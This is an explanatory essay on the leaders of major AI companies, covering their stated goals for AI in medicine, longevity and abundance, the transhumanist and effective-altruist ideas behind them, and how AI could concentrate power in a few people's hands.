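# Why AI company leaders build AI, and how their aims bear on the concentration of power in their hands

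## Who runs the leading AI companies, and what counts as power here?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which now also write software and carry out long tasks by themselves. The founders, chief executives and controlling shareholders of these companies are the AI company leaders. Many of them say that they build AI to cure disease, lengthen life and end scarcity. They also expect the technology to surpass human ability, and they have a large say in how fast it develops, who gets access to it and how it behaves. The most prominent held these roles in late 2026:

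| Company | Leader | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president; runs the ChatGPT product business |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini), part of Alphabet | Demis Hassabis | Co-founder and chair; chief scientist of Alphabet |
| SpaceX, owner of the former xAI (Grok) | Elon Musk | Founder of xAI; chief executive of SpaceX |
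| Meta, owner of Facebook and Instagram | Mark Zuckerberg | Founder, chairman and chief executive |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Satya Nadella | Chairman and chief executive |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive of Microsoft AI, which builds the company's own models |
| DeepSeek, a Chinese company | Liang Wenfeng | Founder and majority owner |

Several of these roles are recent. Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). Brockman's role widened in July, when he took over OpenAI's product business from a departing executive, as PYMNTS reported in *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August. In staff messages that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Sundar Pichai, the chief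 executive of Google and Alphabet, explained that Hassabis would concentrate on long-range strategy, science and Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees the Gemini models and reports to Pichai, but he did not inherit the chief executive title, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Hassabis is still the best-known voice on AI at Google, but other people make the daily decisions about its models.

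The companies are also tied to one another. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI that could be worth more than $100 billion and sells OpenAI's models to its own customers, but it also builds competing models. In October, Suleyman told Microsoft's staff that their in-house base model had beaten the one beneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the computing, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*.

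### What the leaders expect, and what they believe

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. There is no agreed test for it. Hassabis uses the term for a system with every human cognitive ability, and has proposed an "Einstein Test", which checks whether a model trained only on what people knew by 1911 can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports this alongside Amodei's January 2025 forecast of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". A system could meet Amodei's description but fail Hassabis's test, since almost no human could have derived general relativity.

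Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours cites in *Extreme power concentration*, leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but gave even odds for the automation of all human occupations only by 2116. The survey predates the advances of 2025 and 2026, and Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years. But because two similar-sounding questions produced answers almost seventy years apart, it is still worth asking what a leader means by "AGI" before comparing predictions.

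Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. One route from AGI to superintelligence is to automate AI research. A model that does this research as well as people can help build a better model, which can then do the research even better. 80,000 Hours warns that this loop could put one developer far ahead of the others, though it says the loop might also stall and let them catch up.

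The word has also become a brand. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that Musk renamed SpaceX's AI division SpaceXSI in October 2026 after President Donald Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence". Two months earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), Musk had given his engineers' group chat a name that ended in "because we can't compete".

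Two beliefs often accompany these expectations. Techno-optimism is the belief that technology is the main source of human progress and that more of it will solve most problems. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and death. A techno-optimist can reject transhumanism, for example by expecting AI to cure cancer but still thinking that people ought to grow old and die. Effective accelerationism, often written e/acc, is a movement that goes beyond techno-optimism by treating faster technological development, especially of AI, as a moral good.

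AI company leaders hold these beliefs to different degrees. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts sentence by sentence for signs of excessive trust in technology. Members of what he calls the AI executive elite published the texts between 2017 and 2025. He found a broad spectrum, from uncritical faith to a self-aware optimism that he calls benign. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, the texts became more polarised and, on the whole, more trusting of technology. The executives repeatedly admitted a risk and then offered more technology as the remedy. Pérez-Urbina scored the texts with his own coding scheme and treats the scores as rough guides. Executives write such texts for an audience, so readers cannot infer a leader's private beliefs from them.

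### What power means

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". On this definition, power comes in degrees and is easiest to see when somebody objects. A chief executive whose staff all agree with him may have a great deal of power or very little. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adapts Weber slightly, defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, "including over the resistance of others", which also covers cases where nobody resists. Power is then concentrated when a few people can decide outcomes for many, even if the many resist.

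AI company leaders may hold power of four kinds, and a leader strong in one can be weak in another.

Control inside the company is the ability to set its course, allocate its money and machines, and dismiss people. Musk reportedly warned SpaceX engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting scarce AI chips, and asked them to justify the computing they used. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to AGI. Investors who would prefer quicker profits have little recourse because Liang still owns about two-thirds of the company, according to registry filings cited by The Straits Times in *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

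Market power is the ability to set terms for customers, suppliers or rivals because they have no good alternative. Much of it lies outside the companies famous for their models. Stead and Hobbs put the chip designer Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83% in the first quarter of 2026. They add that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. SpaceX has a similar but smaller position because it rents data centres to its own competitors. Anthropic has committed to pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and Google's contract specifies $920 million a month from October 2026. These contracts may give Musk some power over two rivals, but SpaceX also needs their business. IBTimes UK reports that the AI division brings in more than half of SpaceX's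 revenue, and either side may end the Google agreement on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026.

Political influence covers campaign money, access to officials and a voice in public debate. Brockman and his wife had planned a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign fund with no spending limit) that works to elect candidates friendly to AI. They had the money but cancelled the donation because of the reaction to the group. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff the group had become a distraction and that people had come to see it as opposed to safety. Governments also influence companies, as the renaming of Musk's AI division suggests.

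The newest kind of power is control over how a widely used model behaves. Companies choose the aims they train their models towards. Anthropic, for example, wrote a constitution to guide how Claude acts (Business Today, *‘Stop AI development if….’*). The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026. If Google changed how Gemini answers a question about an election or a medicine, the new answer could reach a large share of them within days, and few would know it had changed. Weber's definition fits this case badly, because people do not resist an influence they have not noticed. Stead and Hobbs's wider wording covers it, and they list censorship, persuasion and the selection of information among the ways control of AI could shape what whole populations believe.

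### When power is unchecked

A person's power is unchecked when nobody else can overrule them, remove them or hold them to account. How much power they have is a separate matter. A chief executive who directs billions of dollars has checked power as long as a board is able and willing to dismiss him. The sole owner of a small firm may answer to nobody inside it and still have little effect on anyone outside.

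Leaders have so far needed other people, which has limited their power. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, and company leaders on boards and senior executives. Any of these can refuse to cooperate or turn against the leader. Large projects have also needed many workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes about 1.5 million to run. 80,000 Hours argues that anyone who can use AI workers instead doesn't have to convince as many people that a plan is good, or at least acceptable.

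Companies are already moving towards smaller teams. Arshad (2026) reports in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template* that Nadella regards a group of 11 developers as a model for a company of 223,000. This is evidence of how Microsoft wants to work, but it does not show that Nadella has become any harder for Microsoft's board to remove. The claim that fewer employees will mean fewer checks on the CEO remains a forecast.

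Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only when AI has let one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement has become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. No AI company leader is near that point today. 80,000 Hours, which ranks this danger among the world's most pressing problems, notes that no company earns as much as 1% of global output and that over two billion people live in electoral democracies. It also names forces that could keep power spread out, such as strong commercial competition that puts capable models in many hands. But it worries that AI may advance faster than institutions can adapt.

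### Motive, justification and incentive

People who argue about AI company leaders often confuse their motives, justifications and incentives. A motive is why someone acts. A justification is the reason that person gives to others. An incentive is whatever the person's position rewards, whether or not they care about the reward.

Motive, justification and incentive differed in the case of Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) reports a possible motive: in a message that day, Amodei recalled losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and wrote of AI's promise for medicine. His justification for building a technology he considers dangerous was the "race to the top", the idea that if Anthropic makes the right choices on safety and still succeeds, its competitors will want to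 do the same. The incentive was financial, as Amodei and his six co-founders each made about $280 million from selling shares and kept a stake worth about $23 billion each (Bond, 2026, *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*).

Suppose Anthropic then had a profitable new model whose safety its researchers doubted. A wish to spare other families the same loss might be a reason to release it quickly, since patients are waiting. The race-to-the-top argument would require delay, because it fails if Anthropic cuts corners. The shares would be a reason to release the model, unless investors feared an accident more than they wanted the revenue. In the same message, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to business pressure, which means putting safety before the financial incentive when they conflict.

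A leader's potential gains, stated justifications and motives also call for different evidence. Company filings show what a leader stands to gain and speeches record the justification, but there is no comparable record of motives. For example, when Amodei recalled his father's death in the listing-day message, the story also helped make the case for the company, whatever part it plays in his own thinking.

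A leader without shares can still want status or the chance to decide how AGI arrives, and company filings don't measure those incentives. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI and draws a reported salary of around $76,000 a year, though he has grown rich from other investments. Brockman, who runs the company with him, has a stake that investors valued at nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. Altman has called his decision to forgo equity a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing".

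A leader's incentives and sincerity don't determine whether his justification is right. Amodei's grief and his $23 billion therefore don't settle whether the race to the top works. That depends on whether OpenAI, Google and the others copy Anthropic's precautions.

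## What do these leaders say AI is for?

Most AI company leaders have published essays or letters about what they want from AI, and nearly all of them promise progress against disease. They differ on how much else should change, such as energy prices and human lifespan, and on how much AI can do without waiting for laboratories, hospitals and regulators.

### Amodei's argument about biology

Amodei makes the most detailed case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He worked in biology before AI, and in 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he had switched from physics to biology after his father's death in 2006.

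In the essay, Amodei assumes that "powerful AI" already exists, meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could do for medicine in its first five to ten years.

Amodei first considers what would hold AI back. More intelligence may add little to a laboratory, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. He names five limits: processes in the outside world take time, data may be missing, some systems are too complex to predict, laws and customs restrict what people may do, and physical laws cannot be broken. The first three matter most in biology, where cells take days to grow and some studies of people take decades.

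Amodei still expects a large speed-up, because he estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major technique or insight a year, such as mRNA vaccines or CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. He gives three reasons to think that talent limits the supply of such discoveries. The same few researchers often make several of them. Many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Finally, successful projects often began with little money. He also argues that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of the AI could pursue them at once, designing experiments and directing robots or people to run them.

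Amodei concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He doubts that a century of progress could happen in a single year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence. He acknowledges that the tenfold figure is a guess, and the CRISPR example supports it less than it seems to. People could tell that CRISPR was overdue only after somebody had made it work. In the 1980s it was one of many bacterial oddities, and an AI that investigated all of them would have needed a lot of laboratory time.

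If Amodei is right, doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cure most genetic disease and prevent Alzheimer's. He also expects better treatments for diabetes, obesity, heart disease and autoimmune disease, and cures or very effective treatments for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more. In support, he notes that cancer death rates have dropped by about 2% a year for decades. But at that pace the death rate would fall by 87% in 100 years, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years, so his forecast requires AI to achieve more than a century of progress at the past rate, and to do it in less time.

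Amodei also suggests that the human lifespan could double to about 150. Life expectancy rose from around 40 to 75 during the 20th century, so he considers another doubling in line with the trend. He admits that the first doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, while the next would require slowing ageing itself. The average person would have to live well past the age of the oldest person on record, who died at 122. As evidence that this is possible, Amodei cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and turtles that live for 200 years. He adds that once people live to 150, they may gain enough time for further advances to let them live as long as they want, though he does not guarantee that this is biologically possible.

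Amodei concedes that drug-resistant hospital infections and some rare cancers may persist, and that existing damage from Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse. Even if lifespan had doubled, nobody could confirm it within ten years. He says his list is "not based on any rigorous methodology". He is also wary of his own role and criticises AI company leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in it he questioned whether society is mature enough for the power it is about to receive.

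### Hassabis and the plan to solve intelligence first

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. AlphaFold is his best evidence that AI can solve other problems. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and finding a single shape could take years of laboratory work. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of over 200 million proteins, and more than three million researchers use it, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

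In April 2025 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's CEO, whether AI could end disease. Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025) quotes him as saying that the goal was "within reach", "maybe within the next decade or so". Headlines such as ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* (2025) made his answer sound firmer than it was. He has been more specific about drug discovery. In September 2025 he said he would like to see it take months instead of years within "the next couple of years", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025). By February 2026 he was telling interviewers that drug discovery could become "1,000 times more efficient" if it moved from the laboratory bench to the computer.

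Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 and still runs, is meant to prove this. Its software predicts how tightly a candidate molecule will bind to a protein, so that chemists can make and test only the most promising ones. Investors have put in $600 million (March 2025), $2.1 billion (May 2026) and $5 billion (November 2026), which MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) totals at $7.7 billion. The drug company Eli Lilly also paid $45 million upfront for joint research, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*.

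The company has been slower to reach patients. It has 17 drug programmes, but R&D World reports that in January 2026 Hassabis moved its first clinical trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the $5 billion on November 17, Hassabis said the money would help drive the first programmes "towards clinical trials". A year's delay is ordinary in this industry, but this one came before the trials, in the part of the work that AI is supposed to speed up.

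Google had tried to tackle ageing much earlier. In 2013 it founded Calico, which studies why bodies age, and in 2014 Google and the drug maker AbbVie each committed up to $750 million to a partnership at Calico. One of Calico's leading drugs failed in a trial for the nerve disease ALS in January 2025. Sergey Brin, who controls Alphabet with Larry Page, has a personal reason to care about such research. He wrote in 2008 that his mother had Parkinson's disease and that he had inherited a gene that raises his risk. He has since given more than $1 billion to research on the disease. Hassabis tends to describe his motive as curiosity about how nature works.

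### Altman on abundance

Altman writes more about price than about disease. In the June 2025 blog post "The Gentle Singularity", Altman (2025) argued that intelligence and energy have long been the two limits on human progress. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of the electricity it uses. With plenty of both, and good government, he wrote, people could "theoretically have anything else".

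Altman had set out the economics that February in "Three Observations". First, a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each equal gain requires multiplying the resources. Second, the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Third, the value of each further gain rises so steeply that ever larger investments are still worth making. Without the third observation, further gains would soon be too expensive to justify. Altman cites scaling laws for the first observation and prices for the second, but gives no figures for the third.

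In September 2025 he used medicine to argue for more data centres. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI could perhaps find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on Earth, and that nobody should have to choose between them. He therefore wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He was treating cancer as a problem that enough computing could solve. On Amodei's account, much of the wait is for cells, animals and patients, and more computing would not shorten that part.

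Altman also promises to spread the benefits of AI. "We want to flood the world with intelligence," he said in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A month later, he wrote in *Our principles* that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not be made by AI companies alone (Altman, 2026). In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the company three goals: to automate AI research, to speed up economic growth, and to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They think AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, well before everyone on Earth is likely to have a personal AGI. Between those two dates, OpenAI would have an advantage over its users.

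His investments follow the same themes. In 2021 he put $375 million into Helion, a company that wants to generate cheap electricity from nuclear fusion. He wrote in July 2022 that Helion was on pace, by 2024, to get more energy out of fusion than it put in, but it missed that date. He also provided all of the first $180 million for Retro Biosciences, which hopes to add ten years to the average life. He said he had emptied his bank account for the two causes (Fight Aging!, *Background on the Funding of Retro Biosciences*, 2023). In January 2025 Retro was seeking another $1 billion, some of it from Altman, according to Fortune (2025). Its first trial began in December 2025, when eight people in Australia took an oral drug meant to help brain cells clear waste, according to Core Memory. In May 2026 Retro said its latest fundraising valued it at $1.8 billion, according to STAT.

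The smallest of these commitments was Altman's refundable $10,000 payment to join a waiting list at Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains so well that somebody could later upload their contents to a computer. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2018 that he was one of 25 people who had paid. The procedure kills the patient, so the company intended it for terminally ill people. In 2017 Altman had written that a merger of people and machines was "probably our best-case scenario", arguing that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. By 2025 he was describing a merger as an option, and expected that "at least some people" would choose it.

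### Musk and Zuckerberg

Musk founded xAI in 2023 "to understand the true nature of the universe". He also presented this as a safety plan, arguing that a very curious AI would want to keep people around because they are interesting. He has spoken about Mars for much longer. He wants SpaceX, which he founded in 2002, to build a city there that could survive without supplies from Earth, so that a single catastrophe could not end humanity.

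Musk plans to merge people with machines through Neuralink, a brain-implant company he co-founded in 2016. He says its long-term purpose is a "symbiosis" that lets people keep up with AI. He had invested about $100 million of his own money by 2019, and the company raised $650 million from investors in June 2025. The first person to receive an implant, a man paralysed in an accident, got it in January 2024 and used it to move a computer cursor. Such implants could matter a great deal to paralysed people, but moving a cursor is a long way from thinking as fast as an AI.

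Musk has been less keen on long life. In 2022 he told an interviewer that people should not try to live for a very long time, because most never change their minds and society would suffocate. At Davos in January 2026 he called ageing a "very solvable problem", according to Fortune (2026), though this does not necessarily mean he wants it solved.

In a July 2025 letter titled "Personal Superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that he wants everyone to have an AI that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals, make things and be a better friend. He contrasted this with rivals who, he said, would automate all useful work and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output". He also predicted that smart glasses, which Meta sells, would become people's main computers.

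Zuckerberg pursues his medical ambitions mostly through philanthropy. In a December 2015 letter to their newborn daughter, he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. In September 2016 they committed $3 billion over ten years towards a plan to "cure, prevent or manage" all diseases by the end of the century. Chan is a paediatrician, and at the launch she described telling parents that their child had leukaemia. In November 2025 the couple made Biohub, their network of biology institutes, the main focus of their giving and put AI at the centre of its work. Their goal is easier to reach than the one Hassabis was asked about, because it allows several more decades and a disease that patients can live with counts as a success.

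### What has reached patients

No drug that AI discovered or designed has full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). New drugs normally pass through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Three candidates had reached Phase 3 or gone beyond it by mid-November 2026:

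| Drug and developer | Condition | Stage | Next step | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis, a skin disease | FDA review | Decision due in early 2027 | Machine learning and physics simulations helped assess over 13,000 compounds |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Phase 3; first patient in September 2026 | Results expected around October 2029 | Generative AI proposed both the protein to block and the molecule |
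| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Phase 3; first patient in January 2026 | Results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 | AI improved an antibody |

Zasocitinib clearly works. PharmaShots' *Takeda Reports Topline P-III (LATITUDE) Trials Findings on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* reports that its two Phase 3 trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 adults. After 16 weeks, about 70% of those who took the drug had clear or almost clear skin, against 11–13% on placebo. AJMC (2026) notes that such results used to require injections. It is less clear how much credit AI deserves. The drug acts on a protein that researchers already knew to target, and the head of research at Nimbus, which discovered the drug, says that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

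Rentosertib is a better test of the leaders' claims because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Results from so few people often shrink in larger trials. The Phase 3 trial will treat about 320 patients in China for a year.

According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, a third of those pass Phase 2, and 25–30% of those pass Phase 3. So only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. AI could improve the odds by choosing better targets and molecules, but at least two earlier AI candidates have failed, and the sample is too small to show a higher success rate.

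The FDA's typical durations for trials add up to roughly two to seven years before its own review begins. A molecule that AI designed quickly would still have to go through these trials. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. A drug with a large effect can move faster, and he points out that regulators cleared the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months.

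He is right about the statistics, but a large effect removes only some of the delay. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and even with strong results and a priority review, it will have taken about seven years to reach a regulatory decision. The COVID-19 trials finished quickly partly because they enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers while the virus was spreading fast. Researchers testing a drug against ageing would have to wait for people to age unless they found a reliable early sign that it worked, which is why Amodei calls for better biological markers.

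Safety trials also need many participants, however well a drug works. A trial must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. Healthy people who might take an anti-ageing drug for decades would reasonably want more evidence than that. Manufacturing adds further delay, especially for CAR-T, a cancer treatment Amodei admires, because technicians usually have to engineer each patient's own immune cells. AI may improve these steps, but companies still have to build factories and wait for cells to grow.

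### Where the aims part

Amodei's hopes are close to transhumanism, though he avoids the word and dislikes the science-fiction tone that often goes with it. He wants people to have full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction, and perhaps to live as long as they like. Altman has funded research into extending life and welcomed the idea of humans merging with machines. Musk also wants that merger but has argued against very long lives. Hassabis's and Zuckerberg's medical goals don't require merging with machines or living very long lives.

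Their aims also call for different kinds of AI. AlphaFold, which Amodei describes as "a narrow tool in a narrow domain", does one job, and the methods behind zasocitinib were similarly specialised. The drugs now closest to approval are therefore better evidence for specialised AI in medicine than for the general systems that most of these leaders are racing to build. Amodei's compressed century depends on general AI that can do nearly everything a biologist does, and Altman's abundance depends on superintelligence. In late 2025 Suleyman proposed a middle course at Microsoft called "humanist superintelligence", with systems that would exceed human experts on particular problems such as medical diagnosis but stay within set limits.

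## Where did the transhumanist aims come from?

A small circle of writers and enthusiasts discussed longer lives, machines smarter than people, and merging people with machines long before DeepMind or OpenAI existed. But people can arrive at the same hope independently, so a resemblance between an old essay and a chief executive's blog post is weak evidence of influence. Documented links are better evidence, such as a book that a founder says he acted on, an introduction to an investor, or a job offer.

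### Huxley and the Extropians

The British biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism", although Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of transhumanism* traces it to a 1940 paper by W. D. Lighthall. In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, Huxley argued that humans had evolved the ability to understand evolution and now determine its future direction, whether they want to or not. He thought most people develop only a small fraction of their abilities. He wanted scientists to explore what humans could become as thoroughly as explorers had mapped the Earth, so that humanity as a whole could "transcend itself". He proposed to achieve this mostly through education, spiritual training and better surroundings, along with a policy to curb population growth. He did not mention computers or an end to ageing.

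The Extropians added both. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The name was coined as the opposite of entropy, the physical measure of disorder. "I enjoy being human but I am not content," More said in 1994. The Extropians saw death, limited intelligence and confinement to Earth as problems to solve with technology, and wanted individuals to be free to use the solutions.

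Huxley had wanted to improve humanity through social policy, but the early Extropians were libertarians. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that this was because the crimes of the Nazis and of Stalin led many optimists to distrust any central plan to improve humanity and put their hopes in science and technology instead. Bostrom was part of the movement himself. As a graduate student in the 1990s, he was active on the Extropians' mailing list, where he insisted that "transhumanism" should refer to technology, so that it would not cover religious believers in an afterlife. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association.

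### The singularity and the dragon

The idea that AI could speed up its own improvement is older than the AI companies. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good called it an "intelligence explosion". Writers later called the resulting break in history the singularity, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted when it would happen. He reasoned that people use each generation of tools to build the next, so progress multiplies, while most people expect it to grow by steady additions. For example, someone who earns a dollar a day has $31 after 31 days, while someone who starts with a dollar and doubles it daily has more than a billion.

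Kurzweil has long predicted that by 2029 AI will do everything a person can, and that by 2045 people will have merged with machines and multiplied their intelligence a billionfold. He also expects medicine to start adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so that anyone who survives until then could live for centuries. Like Amodei, he lost his father early. The science journalist Adam Becker (2025) reports in *More Everything Forever* that Kurzweil keeps 50 boxes of his father's things and expects an AI to recreate his father from them and from DNA in the grave.

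Unlike Kurzweil's forecast, *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) makes a moral argument. In the story, a dragon demands thousands of people to eat every day. The king builds a railway to deliver them, and his moral adviser says that being eaten gives human life its dignity. After many centuries, engineers build a missile and kill the dragon, and the king weeps because they could have started years earlier. The dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom argues that the people in the story plainly ought to kill it, and that we ought to end ageing because our situation is the same in every morally relevant way. He wants more years of health, and sees no point in adding years of sickness.

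The argument depends on comparing ageing to a dragon. Ending ageing would change how often people have children, when the young inherit and how long the powerful keep their posts, whereas killing a dragon leaves everyone else as they were. Musk makes this kind of objection when he complains that society would suffocate if nobody died. Bostrom acknowledges that overpopulation could become a problem, but trusts people to adapt. A critic has to explain why the difficulties would be worse than the deaths that ageing causes.

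The fable also supports more caution than its moral suggests. A week before the planned launch, the scientists tell the king that the missile is ready. Firing it at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would mean a four-year delay, so he orders more checks. At 100,000 deaths a day, about 146 million people would die in four years, so waiting a week saves lives on balance if the checks reduce the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point.

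### How the ideas reached the companies

The clearest case is Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Suleyman. He told TIME in 2023 that he had read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, and had concluded there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, where he wrote a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". He met Hassabis in London in 2009.

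DeepMind's founders then looked for money among people who already believed in AGI. The programme of the 2010 Singularity Summit, listed in *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up*, included talks by Hassabis, Legg, Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who warned that the technology could destroy humanity. Legg brought Hassabis to the summit, according to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. The investor Peter Thiel funded it, according to the database LittleSis.

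Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes how Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who shared Yudkowsky's worries, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, according to his comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

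These contacts show who helped DeepMind reach investors, but they are weaker evidence of what Hassabis believed. His talk at the summit was about neuroscience and machine learning, and few other investors in 2010 would have listened to a plan to build AGI. Kurzweil's influence on Legg is better established. Legg describes it himself, and it led him to change his career.

Google's link to transhumanism was its co-founder Larry Page, who personally invited Kurzweil to join as a director of engineering in 2012. About two years later, Google bought DeepMind. Kurzweil was hired to work on machine learning and language, so his appointment doesn't show that Google had adopted his timetable, but Page's views were close to his. In July 2015, at Musk's 44th birthday party in California, Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would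 one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours his own species over digital life.

Metz and colleagues spoke to two people who attended the party, but Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates the quarrel with Page to 2013, so the details are less certain than the fact that the two men disagreed. Musk has called the insult "the last straw", and he co-founded OpenAI later in 2015. He was also angry that Google had bought DeepMind, in which he had invested, but he leaves that motive out of his account. Musk also hopes to merge people with machines, so the two men agreed on more than the quarrel suggests, but Page was willing to let the best intelligence win even if it was not human.

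In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) repeats this as if Altman thought he already deserved it. Yudkowsky probably didn't take Altman's remarks as praise, because by then he expected AGI to kill everyone.

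### Effective altruism, longtermism and accelerationism

Amodei's recorded ties are to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how their money or careers can do the most good. Metz et al. write that Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic to build AI under the tight controls that effective altruists favoured. Effective altruists don't have to hold any transhumanist belief, and someone can donate mosquito nets to prevent malaria, for example, without being interested in extending the human lifespan.

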